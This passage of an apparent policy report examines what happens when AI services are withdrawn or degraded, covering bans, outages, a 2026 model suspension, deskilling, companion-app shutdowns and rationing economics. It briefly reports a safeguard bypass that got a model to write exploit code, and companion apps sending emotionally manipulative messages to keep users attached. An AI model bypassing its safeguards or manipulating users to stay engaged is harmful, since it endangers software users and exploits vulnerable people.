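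This design is weaker than a study of a sudden ban because it doesn't compare the same scientists before and after they lose access. The countries also differ in how much their scientists want the tool. Researchers who write in a second language have more reason to use ChatGPT to correct their English, so use could be higher in a blocked country even if the block had cut it substantially. The result therefore doesn't show that blocking increases use. It is still fairly good evidence that blocking a country does not make use rare among skilled and motivated people, which matters when access is withheld for safety because sophisticated attackers are also skilled and motivated.

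### Outages

When a provider's servers fail, everyone who depends on them loses access at once, usually without warning. Outages are much shorter than bans, but there are thousands of them, so one unusual week affects the results less.

*AIDA* (2026) describes a registry of 5,868 outages at 30 AI providers and compares them with trading by automated programs, or bots, on two cryptocurrency networks, Ethereum and Base. Some bots profit from price differences between exchanges, and others from placing orders just before and after somebody else's trade. The trading data cover about 5 million transactions by 8,516 addresses on Ethereum and 1.1 billion trades over 22 months on Base.

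During outages, people deployed less new trading code, while existing bots kept trading as usual. The amount of new code unrelated to trading did not change, nor did the amount created automatically by other programs. A general fault in the networks is therefore unlikely to explain the drop.

The traders evidently used AI to write the bots, but the finished bots did not need it to run. In such cases, a short interruption delays new work while existing software keeps running. A product that sends every customer's question to an AI model would stop working within seconds. The output lost therefore depends on whether a business uses AI to build its product or to run it.

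Outages are less suitable for predicting the effects of a long pause. Someone who expects the service back by evening can postpone a task and lose little by finishing it the next day. In a pause of several weeks, people have to find a replacement or give up on the task. Outages may also be more common when demand is high, in which case their timing is not quite random.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

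The largest known withdrawal of a leading model on government orders came in June 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was open only to selected partners for defensive security work.

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an order under US export controls to suspend access to Fable 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users. Its other models stayed available.

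National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the 2026 restriction the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) compares it with earlier controls on encryption, which the government had largely dismantled by 2000 after the technology spread through academic papers and open-source software. The 2026 restriction was new in targeting a running service. A provider can switch off a service on its own servers within hours, which nobody could do to copies of an encryption program.

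The cut-off was abrupt. According to am.ee's Estonian report *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*, Anthropic told developers that new sessions would open with the user's default model or the older Claude Opus 4.8, sessions already running on Fable 5 would end in an error, and other companies' software that called Fable 5 would stop working. Businesses that had set their software to use Anthropic's newest model automatically could therefore lose a working product without having chosen Fable 5 specifically.

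### The dispute over the reason

According to Anthropic, the order did not specify the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that researchers at Amazon had found a way of phrasing requests that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The order came after the government learned of Amazon's report.

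Anthropic argued that this problem was too minor to justify recalling a commercial model. In its tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and all eight models it tried, including its small model Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It also warned that applying the same standard across the industry could stop all new releases.

The comparison with other models matters because a bypass adds little risk if it only gives attackers what they can already get elsewhere. But the tests covered the flaws in Amazon's report and could not show what else the same method might unlock. Anthropic also had a strong commercial interest in the result.

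Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order. If Anthropic's account is accurate, specialists in that department thought well of safeguards that the order had treated as inadequate. Still, strong safeguards can have a gap worth closing, and the government might reasonably have asked for time if it could not yet judge how serious the gap was.

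The AI researcher Yann LeCun publicly mocked Anthropic, saying its fearmongering had finally been punished. This criticism of how Anthropic talks about its models has no bearing on whether the bypass was dangerous.

### How access returned

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

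Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, the user receives a notice and an answer from Opus 4.8 instead. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to major new models, quick reports of serious bypasses, and computing power for joint research.

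These changes address the bypass but do not obviously address the order's concern with nationality. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it remained unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy the Commerce Department, particularly about access by foreign nationals. Since Fable 5 returned to users in other countries, the restriction on foreigners seems to have been a way to stop the service quickly while the two sides examined the bypass. This is an inference, because no criterion for lifting the order was published.

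Fable 5 also returned with tighter usage limits. Subscribers could use up to half their weekly allowance on it until 7 July and would then have to buy credits. Some programmers complained of a bait and switch, but the limits probably had little to do with the order. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, writes that Anthropic's original reason for them was a shortage of computing power, and that the company extended the offer to 19 July after OpenAI released a comparable model.

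### Where the users went

The suspension is much harder to study than the Italian ban. Anthropic cut off everybody, so researchers can't compare users who lost the model with similar users who kept it. If Anthropic had been able to exclude only foreign nationals, researchers could have compared them with Americans. People had also used Fable 5 for just three days, which gave them little time to build their work around it.

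The only measurement found comes from *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a commentator's study of OpenRouter. OpenRouter is a marketplace where programmers can use hundreds of models, and the study measures its traffic in tokens.

| Week in June 2026 | Total traffic (trillion tokens) | Anthropic's share | Share of GLM, from the Chinese company Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 (before Fable 5) | 24 | 19.1% | 0% |
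| 9–15 (release and suspension) | 29 | 20.7% | 0% |
| 16–22 (GLM-5.2 released) | 32 | 17.7% | 4.7% |
| 23–29 | 32 | 17.6% | 6.7% |

*Quantitative Analysis* concludes that GLM took Anthropic's users, but the data support a weaker claim. The zeros for GLM traffic seem to leave out the older GLM-5.1, whose daily traffic in early June works out at about 1% to 2% of the total. Fable 5 was suspended on 12 June, but GLM traffic was below its usual level from 13 to 15 June and jumped only when GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June.

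A good, cheap model can win users without a ban. According to figures from the research organisation RAND, cited in the same article, Chinese models' share of the world market rose from 3% to 13% within two months of DeepSeek R1's release. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* reports that traffic to Chinese models on OpenRouter grew sevenfold between March and August 2026. That is nearly 50% a month if growth was steady, so some of GLM's growth in June may be part of this longer trend.

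How much share Anthropic lost also depends on the starting week. Its share fell by 3.1 points from the week of Fable 5's release, but by 1.5 points from the week before. From that earlier week, its traffic rose from about 4.6 trillion tokens to 5.6 trillion. If Anthropic had kept its highest share, it would have processed about one trillion more tokens in the last week. GLM's two models gained nearly two trillion over the same period, so even if they took everything Anthropic lost, nearly half of their growth would have come from elsewhere.

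This pattern suggests that most people who lost Fable 5 on OpenRouter switched to another Claude model. Opus 4.8 was available immediately under the same account, and most of them could not use GPT-5.6 because OpenAI had opened it only to a small group of approved customers.

OpenRouter's customers are unlikely to be typical, because the service exists to make switching between models easy. OpenAI had only 3% to 5% of the traffic there in June, which reflects the marketplace more than OpenAI's popularity. The figures also exclude people who used Fable 5 through a subscription or directly from Anthropic.

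### Missing safety outcomes

The evidence on substitution is more consistent than the evidence on lost output. Italians looked for ways around the ban on its first working day, scientists in blocked countries used ChatGPT anyway, and Anthropic's traffic barely fell when its best model became unavailable. Measured output fell, rose or stayed the same, depending on the task and the user.

Because users can easily switch models, a short withdrawal of one may not harm most of them much, provided they can reach another. Easy switching also weakens the safety case for the withdrawal. Someone who moves from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 is still subject to Anthropic's safeguards, but someone who moves to GLM-5.2 can download its weights and run it where no provider can monitor or stop them. Whether total risk rises or falls depends on which users move to which models. Total traffic data cannot show this,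 because a few hundred attackers would be undetectable among trillions of tokens.

None of these studies measured attacks, dangerous requests or accidents. The later Italian study comes closest, because it looked at whether project owners accepted the code, but accepted code can still have security flaws. Researchers could at least test whether losing ChatGPT made software safer by scanning for known types of flaw in the code that Italian and French programmers published in those weeks.

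The most useful evidence about the June suspension would be the number of requests that other providers' safety filters blocked. If blocked requests for hacking help rose at OpenAI and Google after 12 June and fell again after 1 July, that would suggest that misusers had moved to other models. These figures would miss anyone running a downloaded model. The companies would also have to allow for changes in their own filters and for defenders, whose requests can look much like those of attackers. Some of Anthropic's security partners lost access to Mythos 5 in the suspension, and on 30 June the company was still negotiating to restore it to partners abroad. A full count of the suspension's effects would therefore include flaws that defenders found or repaired late because they had lost the model.

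## Studies of people who lose an AI system they rely on

People who lose one AI model can often switch to another, but this doesn't protect everyone. Some may have become worse at doing the work unaided, which matters if no substitute is available. Others are attached to one system and don't accept a different one as a replacement. The evidence on skill comes mainly from performance tests, and the evidence on attachment from what users write about their loss.

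### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspected growths on the screen. A common measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% in 795 examinations to 22.4% in 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6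 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients. The drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

The centres used the tool on some days and not on others, and the result comes from the days without it. It therefore describes doctors who briefly went without a system they still used, which is more like an outage than a permanent withdrawal.

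The main weakness is that the mix of patients may have changed. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The study had no data on how long each doctor spent looking. In the later months, the detection rate with the AI switched on was 25.3%, below the 28.4% from before the centres had any AI, though this difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Either the doctors' skill had fallen further than the tool could make up for, or something else had lowered detection both with and without the AI.

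*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after it was completely removed. The trial measured how often a doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across. Among seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after they lost it. Among six experienced doctors, it was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterward. Neither group did significantly worse after losing AI than before having it.

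The Norwegian paper, which shares an author, Mori, with the Polish study, suggests that the Polish loss may have been temporary, disappearing once doctors stop using the AI altogether. That would be reassuring about permanent withdrawal, but the trial can't establish it. Its experienced doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it, and their results are compatible with a drop of about five points. The less experienced doctors gained about 17 months of practice between the first and last phases, which could hide a loss of skill, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations after the AI was removed.

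Other recent studies are reassuring but have similar limits. According to Pedersen and colleagues, a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues found that unaided detection did not decline after AI arrived, but growing experience may also have affected that result. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who trained with AI later performed better on their own than those who trained conventionally, but they studied only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. Doctors may well lose some skill after months of using AI, but one study with a changing group of patients is weak evidence that they do.

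### Pupils who lose a chatbot before an exam

The best-known classroom experiment is much less exposed to this kind of problem because it randomly assigned classes to different conditions. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam without help. During practice, some classes had only their books and notes. Others had "GPT Base", a chatbot much like ChatGPT, or "GPT Tutor", which was given the correct solutions and told to offer hints rather than answers.

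| Help during practice | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28 | 32 |
| GPT Base | 42 | 27 |
| GPT Tutor | 65 | 32 |

Pupils who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower in the exam (95% interval: about 3% to 30%) than those who had never had a chatbot. Pupils who had used GPT Tutor had by far the best practice scores, but their exam scores were almost exactly the same as those of pupils who had used books.

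An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, examines why. The pupils' most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?", and it answered correctly only 51% of the time. But its logical errors, which were much more common than its arithmetic errors, did not clearly worsen exam results. The researchers conclude that the main problem was pupils using the chatbot as a crutch. Pupils with GPT Base did not realise they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam than they had. A provider that asks its users how well they would manage without a system may therefore get overly optimistic answers.

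The experiment's main weakness as evidence about withdrawal is that the pupils had used the chatbot only for a short practice period. They failed to learn something new rather than losing a skill they already had. The exam came immediately afterwards, so the experiment can't show whether they would have caught up within a week. It also covered only one school.

Newer experiments have found effects in opposite directions. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks that included mathematics and reading. AI improved their results while they had it, but afterwards they did worse without it and were more likely to give up. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay. Those with AI scored higher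 in an unaided test, and a smaller gain remained a week later.

Differences between the tasks may explain some of this disagreement, since a chatbot that explains a new topic gives students information, while one that solves an exercise takes away their practice. Contractor and Reyes also found that the gains lasted among students who used AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them. This agrees with the Turkish result, although students who choose to use AI as a tutor may be better learners anyway. The Turkish experiment is stronger evidence that the system's design matters, because the researchers assigned the type of chatbot.

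### Replika's removal of erotic role-play

Replika is an app that gives each user an AI companion, which can act as a friend, partner or spouse. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. Replika then removed erotic role-play for users everywhere, without warning. Companions that used to join in replied "let's change the subject" instead. On 24 March, seven weeks after the order, the company let people who had signed up before February restore their old companions.

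De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, used software to classify 12,793 posts that 3,784 people made on Reddit's Replika forums in January and February 2023.

| Reddit posts | Before the removal | After the removal |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Share that were negative | 25% | 38% |
| Posts mentioning mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
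| Posts mentioning a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.3%) |

The share of negative posts did not rise like this in the same weeks of 2022, or after a different Replika update in June 2023, so the removal very probably caused the change in what people posted. The posts are much weaker evidence of what happened to users' health, because upset users had more reason to post and 63 posts may come from fewer than 63 people. When the researchers read 100 posts about serious problems such as depression, only 34 explicitly mentioned mental health struggles, and in 32 of those the user blamed the changes to Replika. The researchers write in the paper's summary that the removal triggered deteriorated mental health, but they admit in their discussion of these posts that the design can't establish causation.

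The same researchers asked 120 Replika users how much they would mourn various things if they lost them for ever. On a 100-point scale, users rated their companion at 64, a pet at 75 and a favourite brand at 47. The ratings suggest strong attachment among these users, whom the researchers recruited through Replika's official forums. The grief they expected may differ from what they would feel.

### The closure of Soulmate

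Jaime Banks of Syracuse University studied the complete loss of an AI companion in *Deletion, departure, death* (2024). The companion app Soulmate closed at the end of September 2023, and users had about a week's notice, according to Al-Sibai in *Lonely Redditors Heartbroken When AI "Soulmate" App Suddenly Shuts Down*. Scientific American reports that Banks noticed people discussing the closure online and obtained ethical approval for a study within about 24 hours. She asked 58 users open-ended questions in the days before and after the app stopped working.

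Most participants described a loss that was partly emotional and partly technical, and they compared it to a death or regarded it as one. Syracuse University reports that a few people were only disappointed while others were deeply distraught, and that many turned to online forums for support. Banks worries that people may grieve without help if those around them don't consider the loss legitimate.

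The study is valuable because it reached people while they were losing their companions. But it had no comparison group and didn't measure how participants felt before they heard about the closure, so it can't show how much their wellbeing changed. As in other surveys of this kind, the most attached users may also have been more likely to take part.

### The withdrawals of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default in ChatGPT, then restored GPT-4o for paying users after a backlash. In early 2026, it announced it would end access to GPT-4o through its API in February, and users campaigned under the name #keep4o. Unlike the Soulmate users, these users already had a substitute from the same company.

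Much of the research on these withdrawals collects users' complaints. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) sorts comments in Japanese and English after the August change. Some people mourned a friend, and others complained that the new model reasoned badly or contradicted itself. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) describes users who thought GPT-4o had a personality or soul that no other model could reproduce. Some credited it with helping them through anxiety and depression. One user had named the persona Rui and did not accept that it was still Rui on a different model.

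These comments are good evidence that some users formed strong attachments, but they don't show how common this was or whether anybody's depression became worse. They also mix two complaints that need different remedies. A company can fix poor reasoning in the successor, but improving the successor can't give someone back a particular companion.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) noted in March that no published study had measured the claims behind #keep4o, such as that the newer models were cold. It assessed several generations of GPT models and did not find that a loss of empathy explained the complaints. The study measured only the models' answers, and users can suffer when a familiar companion changes even if the new one is just as kind.

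*A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) overstates the evidence when it describes such separations as unannounced and as "clear empirical proof" of severe physiological and emotional disruption. Soulmate's users had a week's notice, and neither the Replika study nor the Soulmate study included physiological measurements.

### What might soften a withdrawal

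Researchers have tested the effect of letting people return to the old version, but only with imagined losses. De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine that an update had just happened. If the update made their companion cold, they rated their mourning at 51 out of 100 on average, but at 39 if the company also offered to restore the old version. If the update changed nothing, the same offer raised mourning from 8 to 16, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden change. The option helps somewhat, but it suits a commercial update better than a safety withdrawal, because a provider can't offer the old model if that model is dangerous.

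A better substitute may not prevent the loss either. In a similar experiment with 302 users, mourning rose from 14 to 21 when the companion got better at understanding language. When participants imagined that the companion could also be in love with over 600 other users at once, mourning rose to 40, even though they agreed that the app had become more capable.

Advance notice and gradual shutdown can be used more widely, but nobody seems to have tested them. China provided a promising comparison on 15 July 2026, when new rules banned services that "induce emotional dependence". Sixth Tone reports that Alibaba's Qwen closed its companion feature immediately, while ByteDance's Doubao gave users three months to move their characters to a sister app, Maoxiang. Researchers could have surveyed both groups of users in July and October, but no such results are known.

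Moving to another service may also disappoint users. Doubao and Maoxiang run on unconnected servers, so users could not simply carry on where they had left off. *What happens when your AI girlfriend dies?* (Dawson, 2023) describes a Soulmate user who tried to rescue his companion by recreating her elsewhere. Exporting past conversations might help, but a new model given the same history can still behave differently.

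*"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) argues that ending a service is often essential and not harmful in itself, but that ending it abruptly, without helping users, can be traumatic. According to *What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?*, a summary on OpenAI's forum, the paper recommends that companies explain what is changing and whether it is permanent, give users a chance to say goodbye, and help them find new activities and relationships. It also finds that users generally got more closure when they ended the relationship themselves. This doesn't prove that giving other users more control would help them, because people who choose to leave are usually readier to do so.

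| Measure | Best available evidence | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Soulmate users had a week, and some said goodbye | No; there was no group without notice |
| Gradual end | Doubao allowed three months, Qwen none | No; no known outcome data |
| Export of data | Users' attempts to move companions | No; anecdotes only |
| Substitute | Complaints about GPT-5; imagined updates | Partly, but not with a real loss |
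| Return to the old version | Randomised experiment | Yes, but only with imagined updates |
| Explanation and farewell | Recommendations from researchers | No |
| Hints instead of answers | GPT Tutor | Yes, in one school |
| Regular practice without AI | AI-free days in Polish centres | Not directly; the result is discouraging |

Bastani and colleagues mention that the US Federal Aviation Administration advised pilots to limit their use of autopilot to protect their skills. In the Polish centres, however, doctors' unaided detection rate fell after AI was introduced, even though they still did 47% of their examinations without it. If AI caused that fall, ordinary unaided work did not prevent it. Deliberate training with feedback on missed growths might do better, but the Polish study didn't test this.

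The one-day trial of a replacement, suggested earlier as part of a continuity plan, could also include some unaided work. This would at least reveal whether users, like the pupils, had failed to notice how much they depended on help. It would show little about grief, because participants would know that their companion was coming back the next day.

### Whether dependence is the real harm

A defender of withdrawal might say that dependence causes the harm and withdrawal only exposes it. This is largely true of the Turkish pupils, who had already failed to learn the mathematics by the time they closed their laptops. Access to GPT Base in the exam would have raised their marks without teaching them anything. If the Polish drop was entirely a loss of skill, about half of it was present even on days with AI, when detection was 25.3%, down from 28.4% earlier. Turning the tool off lowered detection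 by roughly another three percentage points.

Companion apps may also encourage the dependence. Harvard Gazette's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025) describes research, co-authored by De Freitas, in which many apps answered users' goodbyes with emotionally manipulative messages. These messages increased users' activity in the app after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. A company that keeps people attached this way can't fairly blame them for being distressed when it closes the service.

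The argument is weaker for grief. Someone who talks to an AI companion every evening may be content for years, and De Freitas and colleagues cite research finding that companions reduce loneliness. For that person, most of the suffering begins with the loss. The people most attached to a companion may have had fewer friends or poorer mental health before they downloaded it, so ending the dependence might not leave them as well off as other people.

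Before a first release, a developer should compare offering the system with never offering it, counting all the harm that dependence may cause. Once people rely on the system, the developer has to compare withdrawing it now with withdrawing it later or continuing. Past design mistakes don't reduce the harm of withdrawal to present users, but waiting may make the eventual harm greater if more people become dependent. This is a reason to find problems during a small early stage, when fewer people rely on the system.

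Dependence can also make a system harder to withdraw. Replika restored its old companions after seven weeks, and OpenAI brought back GPT-4o after the backlash in August 2025. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher who considers such attachment itself a safety concern, because a model optimised for emotional closeness can lead its users to oppose its removal. A provider that withdrew a widely loved model after discovering a serious danger in it would face the same pressure to restore it. Providers therefore have a safety reason, as well as a duty to their users, to avoid encouraging attachment.

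## Degraded service as rationing: economic theory and field experiments

A provider that finds it hard to withdraw a service can degrade the service instead. Railway companies were already doing this in the 1840s. In 1849 the French engineer and economist Jules Dupuit asked why third-class carriages had hard benches and often no roof, when a roof would have cost very little. He argued that the companies made poor passengers uncomfortable so that those who could afford second class would pay for it.

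### Why a seller makes a product worse

Economists call such a product a damaged good, after Deneckere and McAfee's *Damaged Goods* (1996). They found many manufacturers that deliberately damage part of their output to charge customers different prices, and concluded that this sometimes makes some people better off and nobody worse off. McAfee (2007), in *Pricing Damaged Goods*, gives the example of Sharp, which hid a button on one version of a DVD player. This let Sharp sell two products, one clearly better than the other, while keeping the low costs of making one machine in large numbers.

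Suppose a company sells a program that costs nothing to copy. Each of 100 firms would pay up to $100 for it, and each of 100 private users up to $40. If the company sells only one version, it earns the most by charging $100, which brings in $10,000 from the firms alone. At $40 everyone would buy, but the company would earn only $8,000.

The company then makes a second version without some functions that firms need. This damaged version is worth $35 to a firm and $30 to a private user, and the company sells it for $29. A firm could now gain $6 by buying the damaged version, so the company has to cut the price of the full version to $94. It earns $9,400 from firms and $2,900 from private users, for a total of $12,300, which is $2,300 more than before. Firms pay $6 less, and private users get a version worth $1 more to them than its price.

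The result changes with 200 private users. A company with one version would charge $40 and sell to everybody, earning $12,000. Selling two versions at $94 and $29 earns $15,200, so the company still prefers to damage the product. But firms pay $54 more than they would have, and private users get a program worth $10 less to them, a total loss of $2,000 in value. In this example, everyone gains from the damaged version only if it reaches people who would otherwise have gone without the program.

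What the seller removes also matters. If the damaged version were worth half as much as the full one to everybody, the company could charge private users $20 for it. Firms could then gain $30 by buying it, so the company could charge them at most $70 for the full version. With 100 users of each kind, it would earn $9,000, less than it earned from the full version alone. *Pricing Damaged Goods* shows that selling a damaged version is unprofitable whenever it is worth the same proportion of the full version to every customer. To profit, the seller has to remove something that matters more to the customers it wants to move to the expensive version.

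### Waiting as a price

Making people wait is another way to ration a service. Naor (1969), in *The Regulation of Queue Size by Levying Tolls*, analysed a queue in which each newcomer sees how many people are there and decides whether to join. Customers arrive at random, and the server deals with μ of them an hour on average. Each customer gets a reward R from the service and loses C for every hour in the queue. A newcomer who finds n people there, including the one at the counter, expects to stay for n + 1 service times and joins if

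R ≥ (n + 1) × C/μ.

Suppose a clerk can serve 12 people an hour, 12 people arrive each hour, a visit is worth $10, and everyone's time is worth $12 an hour. Each service takes five minutes on average, which costs a waiting customer $1. A newcomer who finds nine people there expects to spend $10 worth of time, including their own service, so they break even and join, while one who finds ten goes home.

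A queue of up to ten people is too long for the customers as a group. A newcomer considers only their own wait and ignores the delay they cause to people who arrive later. If the queue can hold at most N people, then in this example every length from 0 to N is equally likely. A share 1/(N + 1) of arrivals find it full, and it contains N/2 people on average, so the total gain per hour is

120 × N/(N + 1) − 6N.

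This is about $49 when N is 10 and $72 when N is 4, the limit Naor's table gives for these values. A limit of 3 does equally well. The table below compares several ways to shorten the queue. The form takes each customer half an hour to complete after the visit and has no other purpose.

| Rule | Longest queue | People served per hour | Customers' net gain per hour | Toll income per hour | Total gain per hour |
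|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10.9 | $49.10 | – | $49.10 |
| $6 toll | 4 | 9.6 | $14.40 | $57.60 | $72.00 |
| $8 toll | 2 | 8.0 | $4.00 | $64.00 | $68.00 |
| Half-hour form | 4 | 9.6 | $14.40 | – | $14.40 |
| Clerk turns people away when four are there | 4 | 9.6 | $72.00 | – | $72.00 |

The $6 toll and the form have the same effect on the queue, because half an hour of a customer's time is worth $6. But whoever collects the toll can spend it or return it to the customers, while the time spent on the form is lost. The form therefore leaves people much worse off than the original long queue did.

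Turning people away produces the same total benefit as charging the toll, and customers keep all of it. Naor warns that such a rule would need careful explanation because it seems to contradict common sense. Haviv and Oz (2015), in *Regulating an observable M/M/1 queue*, suggest other ways to manage this kind of queue without payments.

An $8 toll raises the most money but makes the queue too short. Naor finds that a toll collector interested only in revenue tends to charge too much, a result that depends on his assumption that everybody's time has the same value. Hilderbrand and Edelson (1975) find in *Congestion Tolls for Poisson Queuing Processes* that when people value their time differently, the most profitable toll may be higher than, lower than or the same as the best toll for society.

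How much people value their time also affects who gets the service. Someone who values an hour at $60 would rather pay $6 than wait half an hour, while someone who values it at $5 would rather wait. Replacing a toll with a queue therefore shifts service from people with money to people with time to spare. People with little money don't always have much time, however, which weakens the common argument that queues favour them. A cleaner with two jobs and small children may have neither the money for the toll nor the time to wait.

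A price may also fail to reduce use if people pay it only once. Naor's customers pay for each visit, but subscribers have already paid when they decide how much to use. An article from the business school SMU Cox describes research by Sreekumar Bhaskaran and colleagues, who argue that people then try to get their money's worth, as diners do at an expensive buffet. A higher price can thus reduce the number of subscribers but increase how much each one uses, in which case the provider may do better to limit quality. According to the article, viewing on Netflix increased as its price rose from $8 in 2012 to $13 in 2019. This is weak evidence that the higher price increased viewing, because Netflix was also adding its own films and series.

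### Ordeals

Sometimes the wrong people use a service, even when there is no queue. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, ask how a government can help people in need when it can't observe need directly. One option is an ordeal, a nuisance people must go through to claim a benefit. In their example, the benefit is worth 100 units of wellbeing to one person and 10 to another. If the ordeal reduces wellbeing by 11 units, only the first person will apply.

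People apply if the benefit to them exceeds the burden. An ordeal therefore separates intended recipients from impostors completely if the burden is smaller than the benefit for every intended recipient and larger than the benefit for every impostor. Nichols and Zeckhauser conclude that restrictions must burden impostors substantially more than intended recipients, but their own example works with an equal burden of 11 units on both people, because one of them has much more to gain. If the benefit were instead worth 100 to the intended recipient and 90 to the impostor, an equal burden would have to fall between those values, and the provider would then need a nuisance that was much harder on the impostor.

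Even an ordeal that sorts people perfectly may do more harm than good, because intended recipients must go through it too. Suppose each benefit costs the government 50 units and is worth 100 to an intended recipient and 10 to an impostor. With one of each, the net gain is 10 without an ordeal. An ordeal that deters the impostor but reduces the recipient's gain to 89 raises the net gain to 39. With three intended recipients for every impostor, the ordeal still raises the net gain, from 110 to 117, but with four it lowers it from 160 to 156. An ordeal therefore becomes harder to justify as the share of intended recipients among users grows.

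Lower quality can sort people in the same way. Nichols and Zeckhauser consider a programme that pays $5,000 a year to people with a reported income of $1,000. The intended recipients spend $2,000 on basic housing. Other claimants are impostors who secretly earn another $9,000 and live somewhere better. If the government provides $2,000 worth of basic housing and only $3,000 in cash, the intended recipients lose nothing, but the housing is worth less than $2,000 to the impostors. Making the housing slightly worse than the recipients would choose deters impostors even more. The government can then afford a larger benefit, which may leave the recipients better off despite the worse housing.

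An ordeal can also fall on the wrong person. Nichols and Zeckhauser mention a little girl with viral encephalitis who wanted to be at home. Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, would pay for her care only in hospital, even though hospital care cost substantially more. President Reagan had the requirement waived for her. Nichols and Zeckhauser think the rule might still be efficient on average, since most seriously ill patients would prefer to be in hospital. In *Strategic Sorting*, a later paper on health care, Zeckhauser calls waiting the most common ordeal.

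The theory usually assumes that an hour's delay is harder on the rich, who could have earned more in that time. Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2013) explain in *Ordeal Mechanisms in Targeting* why this may be wrong. A day's lost wages may mean missed meals for a family without savings, while a richer family would hardly notice the loss. The poor may also spend longer on the same ordeal, for example if they walk to an office while others drive.

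### Three field tests

Alatas and colleagues tested an ordeal in 400 Indonesian villages, using a government programme that pays families about $150 a year for six years. The programme is meant for roughly the poorest 5% of the population and screens families with a test of about 30 items, such as the size of their house and whether they own a motorcycle. In half of the villages, chosen at random, officials followed the usual procedure of listing likely families, interviewing them at home and automatically enrolling those who passed. In the other half, people who wanted the money had to travel to a registration site and wait to take the test.

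Poorer families were more likely to apply, even among those who would have passed the test. Recipients in the application villages consumed 21% less per person than recipients in the other villages, and the very poorest families were twice as likely to receive money there. Part of the difference could have come from officials' choice of whom to interview, so the researchers collected the same information about families the officials had left out. They found that requiring applications would still have selected poorer recipients than testing everybody. However, only about 60% of the very poorest families applied.

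The researchers also varied the size of the ordeal at random. Moving the registration site an average of 1.7 kilometres further away reduced the number of applicants by about 17%, but it discouraged rich and poor in similar proportions. Requiring both husband and wife to attend did not improve the selection either. According to their model, the wait would have to triple to at least nine hours to have a noticeable extra effect. Such a wait may be impossible to enforce, because villagers in a pilot with long waits arranged times among themselves to come back. *Self-Targeting* (2016), the published version of the study, confirms that a small application burden improved the selection and that a larger one did not improve it further.

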